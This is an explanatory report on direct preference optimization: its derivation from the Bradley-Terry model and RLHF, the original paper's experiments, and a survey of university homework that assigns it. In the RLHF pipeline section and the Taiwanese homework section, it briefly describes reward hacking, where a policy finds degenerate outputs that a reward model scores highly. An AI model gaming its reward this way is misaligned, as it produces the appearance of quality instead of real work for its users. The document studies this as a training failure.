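# Direct preference optimization as the standard course exercise in preference learning

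## Learning from preferences with a reward model, and without one

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers, and then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model toward answers that score well. DPO trains only the language model, using a single supervised loss on the comparisons. Many university courses now assign DPO as students' first exercise in training a model on preferences.

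Both methods use the same data and have the same objective, and under certain assumptions they produce the same model. The algebra connecting them fills about a page and is worth reading slowly, because most disputes about what a student misses by implementing only DPO can be traced to a particular line of it.

### From a comparison to a score

The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, gives two example answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The first is to practice the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The second begins with sympathy, followed by a suggestion to do a single run-through and get some rest. Suppose a labeler marks the second as better. The prompt $x$, the two responses and the labeler's choice form a preference pair, usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser).

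A preference pair doesn't show how much better the chosen response is, but people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. In *Life after DPO*, a lecture for Stanford's course on natural language processing, Lambert (2024) told students that giving each response an absolute score had not worked, while comparisons had worked and were easy to collect.

Reinforcement learning, however, needs a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, the reward, and that the probability of a labeler preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two scores like this:

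$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, a fact the derivation of DPO depends on.

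The model simplifies preferences by putting all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent a labeler who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats disagreement between two people with different tastes the same way as one person's inconsistency. Such disagreement is common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

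To train a reward model, one takes a network $r_\phi$ that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, and adjusts its parameters $\phi$ until the Bradley-Terry model makes the observed choices likely. The loss is the average of the negative log-probability of each choice over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

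A pair contributes 0.127 to the loss if the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.127 if the chosen response scores 2 points below. This is ordinary binary classification, with the difference between the two scores as the classifier's output.

### The two-stage pipeline

InstructGPT set the pattern that most descriptions of RLHF still follow. Its first stage, before any preference learning, was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate given responses. For InstructGPT, these were demonstrations by hired labelers on about 13,000 prompts. SFT produces a model that answers when asked something, and both later stages start from that model.

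To build the reward model, OpenAI's researchers removed the SFT model's final layer, which turns internal activations into next-token predictions, and trained the network to output a score instead. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all these pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass, since each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in the same batch element. They also shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero, which doesn't affect the loss because it depends only on differences between scores.

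The last stage trains the language model itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and in this role it goes by the name policy, reinforcement learning's word for a rule that gives the probability of each action. Training seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

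Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. We can estimate it by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes it.

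The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on responses from the SFT model or a similar one, and its scores are unreliable for text very different from those responses. In *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert warns that without the reference model a policy can find degenerate or repetitive outputs that score highly, a failure known as reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty also preserves variety, since the policy would otherwise tend to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

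Gradient descent cannot optimize this objective directly because the response is a sequence of randomly sampled discrete tokens, and the score cannot be differentiated through the sampling step. The classic solution is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses and raises or lowers the probability of their tokens based on how the responses score. PPO usually uses four networks, and *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists where each comes from.

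| Network | Starts as | Job | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | SFT model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Result of the previous stage | Scores each finished response | No |
| Value network | Copy of the reward model | Predicts, from an unfinished response, the reward to come | Yes |

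*HetRL* (2025), a paper on running this kind of training across mixed hardware, describes the fixed order of operations in one PPO step. First, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reference model then computes the probability of every token in those responses, the reward model scores each response, and the value network makes its predictions. Finally, PPO updates the policy and the value network.

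PPO uses a value network because the reward model gives only one score per response, while the policy has to change token by token, and a good answer may contain some bad tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the standard method, in which each token receives its own small KL penalty and the last token also receives the full score. At each earlier position, the value network predicts the return from that point on. PPO makes a token more probable if the outcome after it is better than predicted, which gives the token a positive advantage, and less probable if the outcome is worse. The value network is trained at the same time by regression on the observed returns. Its predictions remove much of the noise from the policy update, and when used as a plain baseline they do not change the update's average direction.

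PPO typically uses each batch of responses for several updates, and a clip in its objective cuts off the gradient once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the response was generated. PPO then discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy. Data that the model generates as it trains are called on-policy, while preference pairs collected beforehand are offline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that simpler policy-gradient methods in the REINFORCE family save memory by doing without the value network. For example, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response's score with the average score of the others sampled for the same prompt.

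### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO begins with the observation that the penalized objective has an exact solution on paper. Take a single prompt and any reward function $r$. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so the whole objective fits inside one expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

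Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm as an exponential:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It is positive wherever the reference model's probability is, but it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum,

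$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs that, and gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes this scaling stronger. A reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies a response's odds relative to another by $e^2$, about 7.4, when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by about 1.2 when $\beta = 1$.

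This result was known before DPO, and for training purposes it seemed a dead end, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100. The step that made DPO was to read the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

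Every reward function is thus a log-ratio between its own optimal policy and the reference model, plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and vanishes:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

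What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and fit it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, just as one fits a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and the average is over all pairs in the dataset.

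The DPO loss has the same form as $\mathcal{L}_R$, but it replaces the reward model's output with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. This is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that restricting the reward to this form loses no generality in principle. Reward functions that differ only by a per-prompt constant produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each group of such functions contains exactly one member of the DPO form.

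For each pair, a gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order and shrinks as the ranking becomes correct. This weight matters, since a simpler baseline that raises one probability and lowers the other without it produced nonsense in the 2023 tests, including a summary of a Reddit post that breaks down into repeating the word "when".

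### One pair, with numbers

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so values around -50 are normal for a response of a few dozen tokens. In this example, the reference model assigns -52 to the chosen response and -57 to the rejected one, and $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin between the implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0) = \ln 2 = 0.693$ for every pair in every dataset. An implementation whose first loss is far from 0.693 therefore probably has a bug. The reference model already favors the chosen response by five units of log-probability, but this does not lower the loss.

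After some updates, the chosen response has a log-probability of -50 and the rejected one has a log-probability of -60. The chosen response is now about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as probable. Their log-ratios are $+2$ and $-3$, so their implicit rewards are 0.2 and -0.3. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The gradient weight for this pair, leaving out the factor beta, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.378.

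If the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen to -53 and that of the rejected one to -63, the margin and the loss would have been the same, because the loss depends only on the gap. The policy also didn't have to generate any text, since the calculation used only four log-probabilities of text that already existed.

### When the two methods agree

The derivation shows that DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same optimum under certain conditions, which people often leave out when they shorten the result to "DPO is equivalent to RLHF".

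DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which preferences depend on the difference between two responses' rewards. Without that property, $Z(x)$ would not cancel. Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument to rankings of more than two responses, using a generalization of the model with the same property. The standard reward-model loss also assumes Bradley-Terry, so a violation affects both methods, though not necessarily in the same way.

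Another condition is that training can set the policy's probability for each response to each prompt separately, since the minimization above ran over all possible distributions. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so changing one response's probability also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the nearest approximation to the true reward among the implicit rewards that the network can express, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data.

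In one example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number $\theta$ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO increases $\theta$ to favor it, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. Average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited, honestly labeled data. A reward model free to give each response its own score would have recovered the full ranking, and reinforcement learning against it would have moved $\theta$ the other way. The example is tiny, and the analysis behind it applies when beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, but it shows that clean data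 alone do not guarantee that DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model give the same result.

The limitation can also hurt the two-stage pipeline. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and compare the methods according to whether the policy or the reward model is too limited. If both are rich enough, the methods reach the same optimum. If only the policy class is too limited to represent the optimal policy, DPO does no better than the two-stage pipeline and may do worse. If only the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, the two-stage pipeline does no better than DPO and may do worse, because DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. When both fall short, neither method is better in general, though they tie if the two classes can express exactly the same rewards.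 *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a similar tie for a version of the problem without a reference model, and concludes that in this case training a separate reward model is only a longer route to the same maximum-likelihood answer. Whether a separate reward model is worth training therefore depends on facts about the networks and data that the derivation leaves out.

Finally, the proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability, and recovering the true reward requires comparisons that cover all the responses that matter. A real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them, and the DPO loss does not directly constrain the rest.

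Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence also requires the optimal policy to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 30 units of log-probability, and the true reward gap is 2 with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy shifts the balance by only $2/0.1 = 20$ units and still favors the rejected response by 10. Yang and colleagues conclude that the equivalence fails in such cases, which seems too strong. The substitution into the Bradley-Terry formula is valid whichever response is more probable, and the two-stage optimum is the same policy, with the same wrong preference, as they acknowledge. A weaker version of their warning does hold, because both methods reward improvement over the reference model. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the policy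 still prefers the worse answer, and a poor starting model may need a large correction.

### What the 2023 paper tested

Rafailov and colleagues supported the derivation with three experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure the objective directly. They plotted reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, ahead even of a PPO variant with access to the classifier's scores. Since DPO and PPO share an optimum here, the gap reflects how closely each method approached it, which depends on tuning as well as the algorithm.

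The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging each summary against one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, though two human judges agreed on only 65% of those comparisons. DPO's win rate was also higher, 36% to 26%, when the same models summarized news articles, which neither had trained on.

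The third task, answering single questions from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, has no real PPO comparison. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they had used as the starting point for DPO. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this procedure, which takes far more computation.

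Based on these results, the paper claimed that DPO performs as well as PPO-based RLHF or better, with almost no tuning and a much simpler training setup. The evidence was good for a first paper but narrow for a general verdict, since only one task compared tuned versions of both methods on human preference data. The paper left open how DPO would behave at larger scale, and whether a slight late decline in its dialogue results was a sign of overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

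People adopted DPO before its limits were clear. By the time Lambert spoke at Stanford in May 2024, the method had worked on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2. Lambert called DPO extremely simple to implement. He predicted that for this reason there would be more DPO models than any other kind, and that people would discover the method's limits by building them.

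## Which courses assign DPO, and what they say about why

Instructors picked up DPO about as quickly as model builders did. By spring 2024, roughly a year after the DPO paper, the fourth homework in CPSC 477, Yale's natural language processing course, was on DPO (Yale, 2024). Students answered written questions on the concepts, then used a Google Colab notebook to fine-tune a language model on preference pairs and measure how well it classified text.

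Other courses have followed, most using models with between half a billion and eight billion parameters. The assignments in this section are examples from instructors who put their handouts online, so they overrepresent well-known universities and omit courses that keep their homework behind a login. Searching for DPO assignments also turns up more DPO than searching for reinforcement learning assignments would. The handouts can therefore show what such exercises contain and why instructors chose them, but not what share of courses assign one.

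### A homework about cilantro

In one of the smallest exercises, *GenAI-ML HW7 SFT & RLHF* (林, 徐 and 董, 2025), students at National Taiwan University had to teach a language model their professor's opinion of cilantro.

The homework has two parts. For 6 of the 10 points, students use SFT to turn Google's pretrained Gemma 3 4B into a chat model. The other 4 points are for DPO, which the teaching assistants put under "Reinforcement Learning". Students start this part from Google's own chat version of Gemma, so it doesn't depend on how well they did on the first.

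Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the training data, which has 50 questions for each of ten foods about whether the food goes well with cilantro. Each question has one answer in favor and one against. Students sort the ten foods into a liked list and a disliked list. The answer in favor becomes the chosen response in all 50 pairs for a liked food, and the answer against becomes the chosen response for a disliked food, so students label 500 preference pairs by making ten decisions. The professor's real taste hardly matters, because the exercise's questions set how many foods go on the liked list but not which ones.

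Students then run the supplied code five times and compare the model's answers to ten test questions before and after training. Each run takes two to three minutes on a free Colab GPU. They vary the share of liked foods, the number of passes over the data (one or three) and the number of pairs (50 or 500). In the last question, students give the loss at the start of training, which is 0.693, and explain what it means.

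Varying the share of liked foods is probably the most instructive of these comparisons. If a student puts all ten foods on the liked list, the model can get every pair right by approving of cilantro in every food. With five foods on each list, it has to learn which foods are on which list. Students control little else. Claude wrote both responses in every pair, so Gemma generates no text during training.

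An earlier version, from the university's spring 2025 machine learning course, covered the two-stage pipeline at greater length. *Machine Learning HW7 RLHF* (鄭, 袁 and 陳, 2025) had students train Llama 3 8B on 50 pairs about whether it is ethical for AI to generate art in the style of Studio Ghibli. Students then tested how far the model's new opinion generalized by asking it about Disney-style pictures and Bach-style music, and by asking in Chinese.

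Questions on papers were worth 5.5 of the grade's 10 points, including 1.5 points for questions on InstructGPT. Students never trained a reward model, but they had to explain how OpenAI kept its reward model from overfitting to shuffled comparisons, and to name symptoms of overoptimization in ChatGPT. They also calculated the reward-model loss for a pair with scores of 3.0 and 1.3, which is $-\ln\sigma(1.7)$, or about 0.168.

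The fall version has no graded reading. Its prerequisites include the recorded lecture that the spring assistants linked to their question on overoptimization, so students who watch it may still come across the topic.

### Where the preference pairs come from

As in Taiwan, many of these exercises use "preferences" that don't record what anyone actually prefers. In UNC Charlotte's *ITCS 6101/8101 Homework 6* (2026), students train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer English questions in Spanish. They receive 1,000 general-knowledge questions with English answers, translate the answers by machine, and mark the Spanish version as chosen and the English one as rejected. The handout's simpler worked example trains the model to call itself "Deep Qwen" instead of "Qwen".

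Simon Fraser University uses ORPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model. In SFU's *Homework 4*, the correct output for each instruction comes from the dataset, and the rejected response comes from the model before tuning. The rejected responses are sampled only once, before training, so the data are still offline.

Both exercises use answers that can be checked with a simple rule. SFT on the correct answers alone would probably teach the model much of the same behavior. Students see how a preference loss works, but they don't encounter the situation that makes comparisons useful, where a good answer is easier to recognize than to write.

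A few courses use human judgments. Hugging Face's *Hands-On Exercise*, part of its free online "smol course", trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the dataset used in the DPO paper's third experiment. In *Preference Tuning & Alignment*, from a Stanford course on human-centered language models, Yang tells students to annotate their own preferences and then adapt a model to them. The default course project reuses everyone's annotations.

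EPFL, the Swiss technical university, collected labels on a larger scale for the project in its course CS-552. Menon, Quaedvlieg and colleagues (2024), a student team, describe about 22,000 preference pairs in their *Progress Report*. Students had asked ChatGPT questions from EPFL courses and judged the responses on criteria such as correctness and clarity.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO. After training, the implicit reward ranked 99.7% of the training pairs correctly but only 56.9% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Adding more than 40,000 pairs from other sources raised the held-out figure to 61.6%. The team had the resources for only a limited search over training settings, which may account for some of the gap. They still learned something about overfitting and noisy labels, which an exercise with ten decisions about cilantro cannot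 teach.

The 2025 EPFL project used the term "reward model" loosely enough that students could complete the component of that name without training a separate network to output a score. In *From Questions to Calculus*, Hueber, Kluser and colleagues built theirs by training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and using its implicit reward for ranking. Their final version ranked 79.5% of the pairs in the teaching staff's evaluation set correctly, against 56.6% for the standard Qwen model they used as a baseline.

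### How Stanford's CS336 changed its requirements

Students in Stanford's CS336 build a language model from scratch, and the fifth and last assignment covers alignment. The assignment's requirements have changed in a way that makes it harder to call DPO the standard exercise.

The spring 2024 assignment in Stanford's CS336 asked students to annotate instruction-tuning data and then "Implement and apply RLHF to align the model" (Stanford, 2024). Neither the course site nor the README of Stanford's *CS336 Spring 2024 Assignment 5* (2024) names the algorithm or marks any part as optional. The algorithm was probably DPO. Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025) reuses data from the 2024 assignment and teaches DPO under the heading "'Reinforcement Learning' from 'Human Feedback'", so the staff were evidently willing to use the name RLHF for an exercise without reinforcement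 learning. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show whether DPO was required in 2024.

The required work in Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025) was about solving competition math problems, and the 2025 supplement was "entirely optional". Students first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions. They then used expert iteration, in which the model samples solutions and trains on those that reach the right answer. Finally, they used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several solutions to each problem and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. A program assigns the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one.

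On the 2026 site, Stanford again requires SFT and reinforcement learning on math problems, and lists "safety alignment methods such as DPO" as "Optional Part 2". New York University's adaptation, *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026), omits the preference part and refers interested students to Stanford's site.

CS336 thus now requires an exercise in reinforcement learning, but not the two-stage pipeline. Students sample from the model they are training, which DPO doesn't require. But because a program supplies the reward, they don't learn one from human choices or see what happens when a learned reward is wrong. A short program can check a math answer, but it can't decide whether advice to a nervous speaker is kind.

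Lectures divide time more evenly between DPO and reinforcement learning than homework does. In *Lecture 7* of CS224N, Stanford's introductory course, Diyi Yang (2026) planned 25 minutes for DPO, 20 for RLHF, and 5 for the limitations of reinforcement learning and reward models. The spring 2026 schedule for MIT's 6.861 has one lecture on DPO and related methods and another on policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO.

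### Is DPO the default?

Among these assignments, the University of Toronto project topic *Using RL to Finetune a Language Model* comes closest to the classic second stage. Students use PPO to train DistilGPT2, a very small language model, against a reward model such as a sentiment classifier. The table compares the assignments, with the newest first and undated ones last. The EPFL rows show what one team built each year, and a dash means the course's page does not specify the item.

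| Course | Model | Training data | Methods (required unless marked) | Trains a separate reward model? | Samples from the policy during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS336, 2026 | – | Math problems | SFT, reinforcement learning; DPO optional | No | Yes |
| NYU Building LLM Reasoners, 2026 | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | Math problems and number puzzles | SFT, GRPO | No | Yes |
| UNC Charlotte ITCS 6101, 2026 | Qwen2.5 0.5B for DPO | 1,000 Spanish-English answer pairs | SFT, DPO; GRPO as a bonus | No | Only for the bonus |
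| 林 and colleagues, Taiwan, fall 2025 | Gemma 3 4B | 500 pairs written by Claude | SFT, DPO | No | No |
| 鄭 and colleagues, Taiwan, spring 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 50 pairs written by Claude | DPO, questions on papers | No | No |
| Stanford CS336, 2025 | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | Math problems | SFT, expert iteration, GRPO; DPO optional | No | Yes |
| Hueber and colleagues, EPFL CS-552, 2025 | Qwen3 0.6B | Student and public pairs | SFT, DPO | No, uses the implicit reward | No |
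| Menon and colleagues, EPFL CS-552, 2024 | DeepSeekMath 7B | About 22,000 student pairs, plus public data | DPO | No | No |
| Yale CPSC 477, 2024 | – | – | DPO | No | No |
| Hugging Face smol course | SmolLM3 3B | 10,000 Anthropic dialogues | DPO | No | No |
| SFU Homework 4 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Instructions with correct outputs | ORPO | No | No, only beforehand |
| *Using RL to Finetune a Language Model*, Toronto | DistilGPT2 | – | PPO, compared with SFT | Uses one, such as a sentiment classifier | Yes |

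Eight of the twelve make training on preference pairs a main task. All eight use DPO or its close relative ORPO, and none has students train a separate reward model. "Default" is a fair description in this narrower sense, since instructors who want a homework on preference pairs usually choose DPO. Some courses ask for more than one method. Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines* include both DPO and a policy-gradient algorithm, and CSE 5525 (2026) at Ohio State covers SFT and alignment in one project.

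The claim that courses assign DPO "increasingly" has weaker support. New exercises appeared in 2025 and 2026, but twelve documents are too few to establish a trend, and the one course with records spanning three years had made DPO optional by the second year. At Stanford and NYU, reinforcement learning with checkable answers competes with DPO as the required exercise, and neither course went back to reward models trained on preferences.

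### The reasons instructors give

Stanford's staff give the fullest explanation. They write in their supplement that RLHF "has many moving parts, and has been reportedly difficult to reproduce" outside OpenAI. They describe DPO as "widely popular, for both its simplicity and effectiveness", and add that the resulting models often match or beat those trained with RLHF.

Other instructors explain the choice more briefly. In slides for CS 668, the San Diego State instructor credits the removal of the separate reward model with "more stable and efficient training". In *Part 6* of his teaching notebooks, Nipun Batra describes RLHF as complex and unstable to train, and DPO as "just supervised learning with a special loss". The Taiwanese assistants estimate two to three minutes per run and add, "Colab is enough – yay!" Even the Toronto project, which uses PPO, includes a warning that full-scale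 RLHF requires massive compute.

Rafailov and colleagues gave the same reasons for their method. Their abstract calls DPO "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight", and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reprints the abstract. TRL is the software library used in the exercises at Charlotte and Simon Fraser and in the smol course. Most instructors seem to be passing on the paper's claims. None reports assigning both methods to the same class and comparing the results, and the Taiwanese running times are the only evidence from an instructor's own exercise.

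The TRL library must be part of the explanation, since its ready-made DPO trainer needs only a file of pairs and a few settings from the student. But TRL also has tools for reward modeling and GRPO, as the Charlotte handout mentions, so the trainer alone doesn't explain why instructors choose DPO. Simplicity, stability and low cost, if the claims hold up, are good reasons for an instructor with eighty students and a deadline. But they only make the exercise easier to run, and don't show how much of preference learning it teaches.

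### Does wide use justify the choice?

Popularity is a separate argument. If practitioners train models with DPO, students should know it, whatever its merits as an exercise.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. In *Lecture 6* of his 2026 course, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most "aligned" open models had received only SFT. It took until about the fall to find settings that worked, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr and Tülu 2 then showed other researchers what DPO could do. The DPO chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method's greatest effect as "lowering the barrier of entry" to experiments of this kind, which is close to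 what an instructor wants from a homework assignment.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and practice has since changed. Lambert compares the excitement over DPO in 2024 with that over reinforcement learning in 2025. Some open training recipes still include DPO but add reinforcement learning after it. In Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, DPO is the second of three stages, between SFT and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The institute's Olmo 3 models, from late 2025, follow the same order.

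DPO's wide use is a good reason to teach it, but not to teach it alone. Some training recipes follow DPO with a stage in which the model generates its own responses and learns from their scores, and a student who has trained a model only with DPO has not practiced that stage.

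## The case for simplicity: what a student has to build

The argument for simplicity is that a DPO exercise has fewer components than an exercise on the two-stage pipeline, so students have fewer places to make mistakes and can spend less time debugging and more time on preference learning. Listing the code a student writes is enough to confirm the component count, but whether the smaller count saves time depends on which mistakes remain possible and whether the student would notice them.

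### The DPO exercise in Stanford's CS336

The components are easy to count in the 2025 supplement to Stanford's CS336, because the course staff forbid library code that would hide them. Students may use existing software to load Llama 3.1 8B and generate text, but they write the losses and the training loop themselves. They start the DPO part with a model they have already fine-tuned on instructions.

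Students begin with four files of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They drop every conversation in which the person wrote more than one message, since the two versions of such a conversation may differ in more than the model's answer. They split the rest into prompts, chosen responses and rejected responses. Then they read three "helpful" and three "harmless" examples and write down whether they agree with the labelers. Anthropic's researchers deliberately let the labelers interpret both words, so a student who disagrees with a label has not necessarily found an error.

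Next comes the loss for a single pair. The student's function receives the policy, the reference model, the tokenizer and the text. It puts the prompt and each response into the template used for SFT, adds the token that marks the end of a response, and computes four log-probabilities. Little is left to write after that:

```python
def pair_loss(policy_w, policy_l, ref_w, ref_l, beta=0.1):
    margin = beta * ((policy_w - ref_w) - (policy_l - ref_l))
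    return -F.logsigmoid(margin)
```

A textbook version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which handles a whole batch and also reports an accuracy, still fits in under twenty lines.

When the function passes a unit test, students train for one epoch. The staff suggest one GPU for the policy and another for the reference model, a batch size of 64, a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6. The code processes one pair at a time and adds up the gradients from 64 pairs before updating the policy. Students hold back about 200 pairs for validation and save the model with the highest validation accuracy. Finally, they compare this model with the SFT model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judges the new model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's and checks its replies to harmful requests. Students use two other benchmarks to test whether training has reduced its factual knowledge or arithmetic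 ability.

These DPO problems are worth 8 of the supplement's 61 points: 2 for reading the data, 2 for the loss, and 4 for training and evaluation. SFT is worth 17, and testing the model before and after SFT is worth the other 36. Points don't measure hours, but the split gives reason to doubt the last step of the argument, that the time saved by a short loss goes to studying preferences. In this case the staff gave most of that time to evaluation.

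### What the two-stage pipeline adds

The reward model adds less work than people often assume. The student replaces the SFT model's output layer with a scoring head and doesn't need a reference model at this stage. Anyone who can write `pair_loss` can write the reward-model loss, which takes two scores instead of DPO's four log-probabilities.

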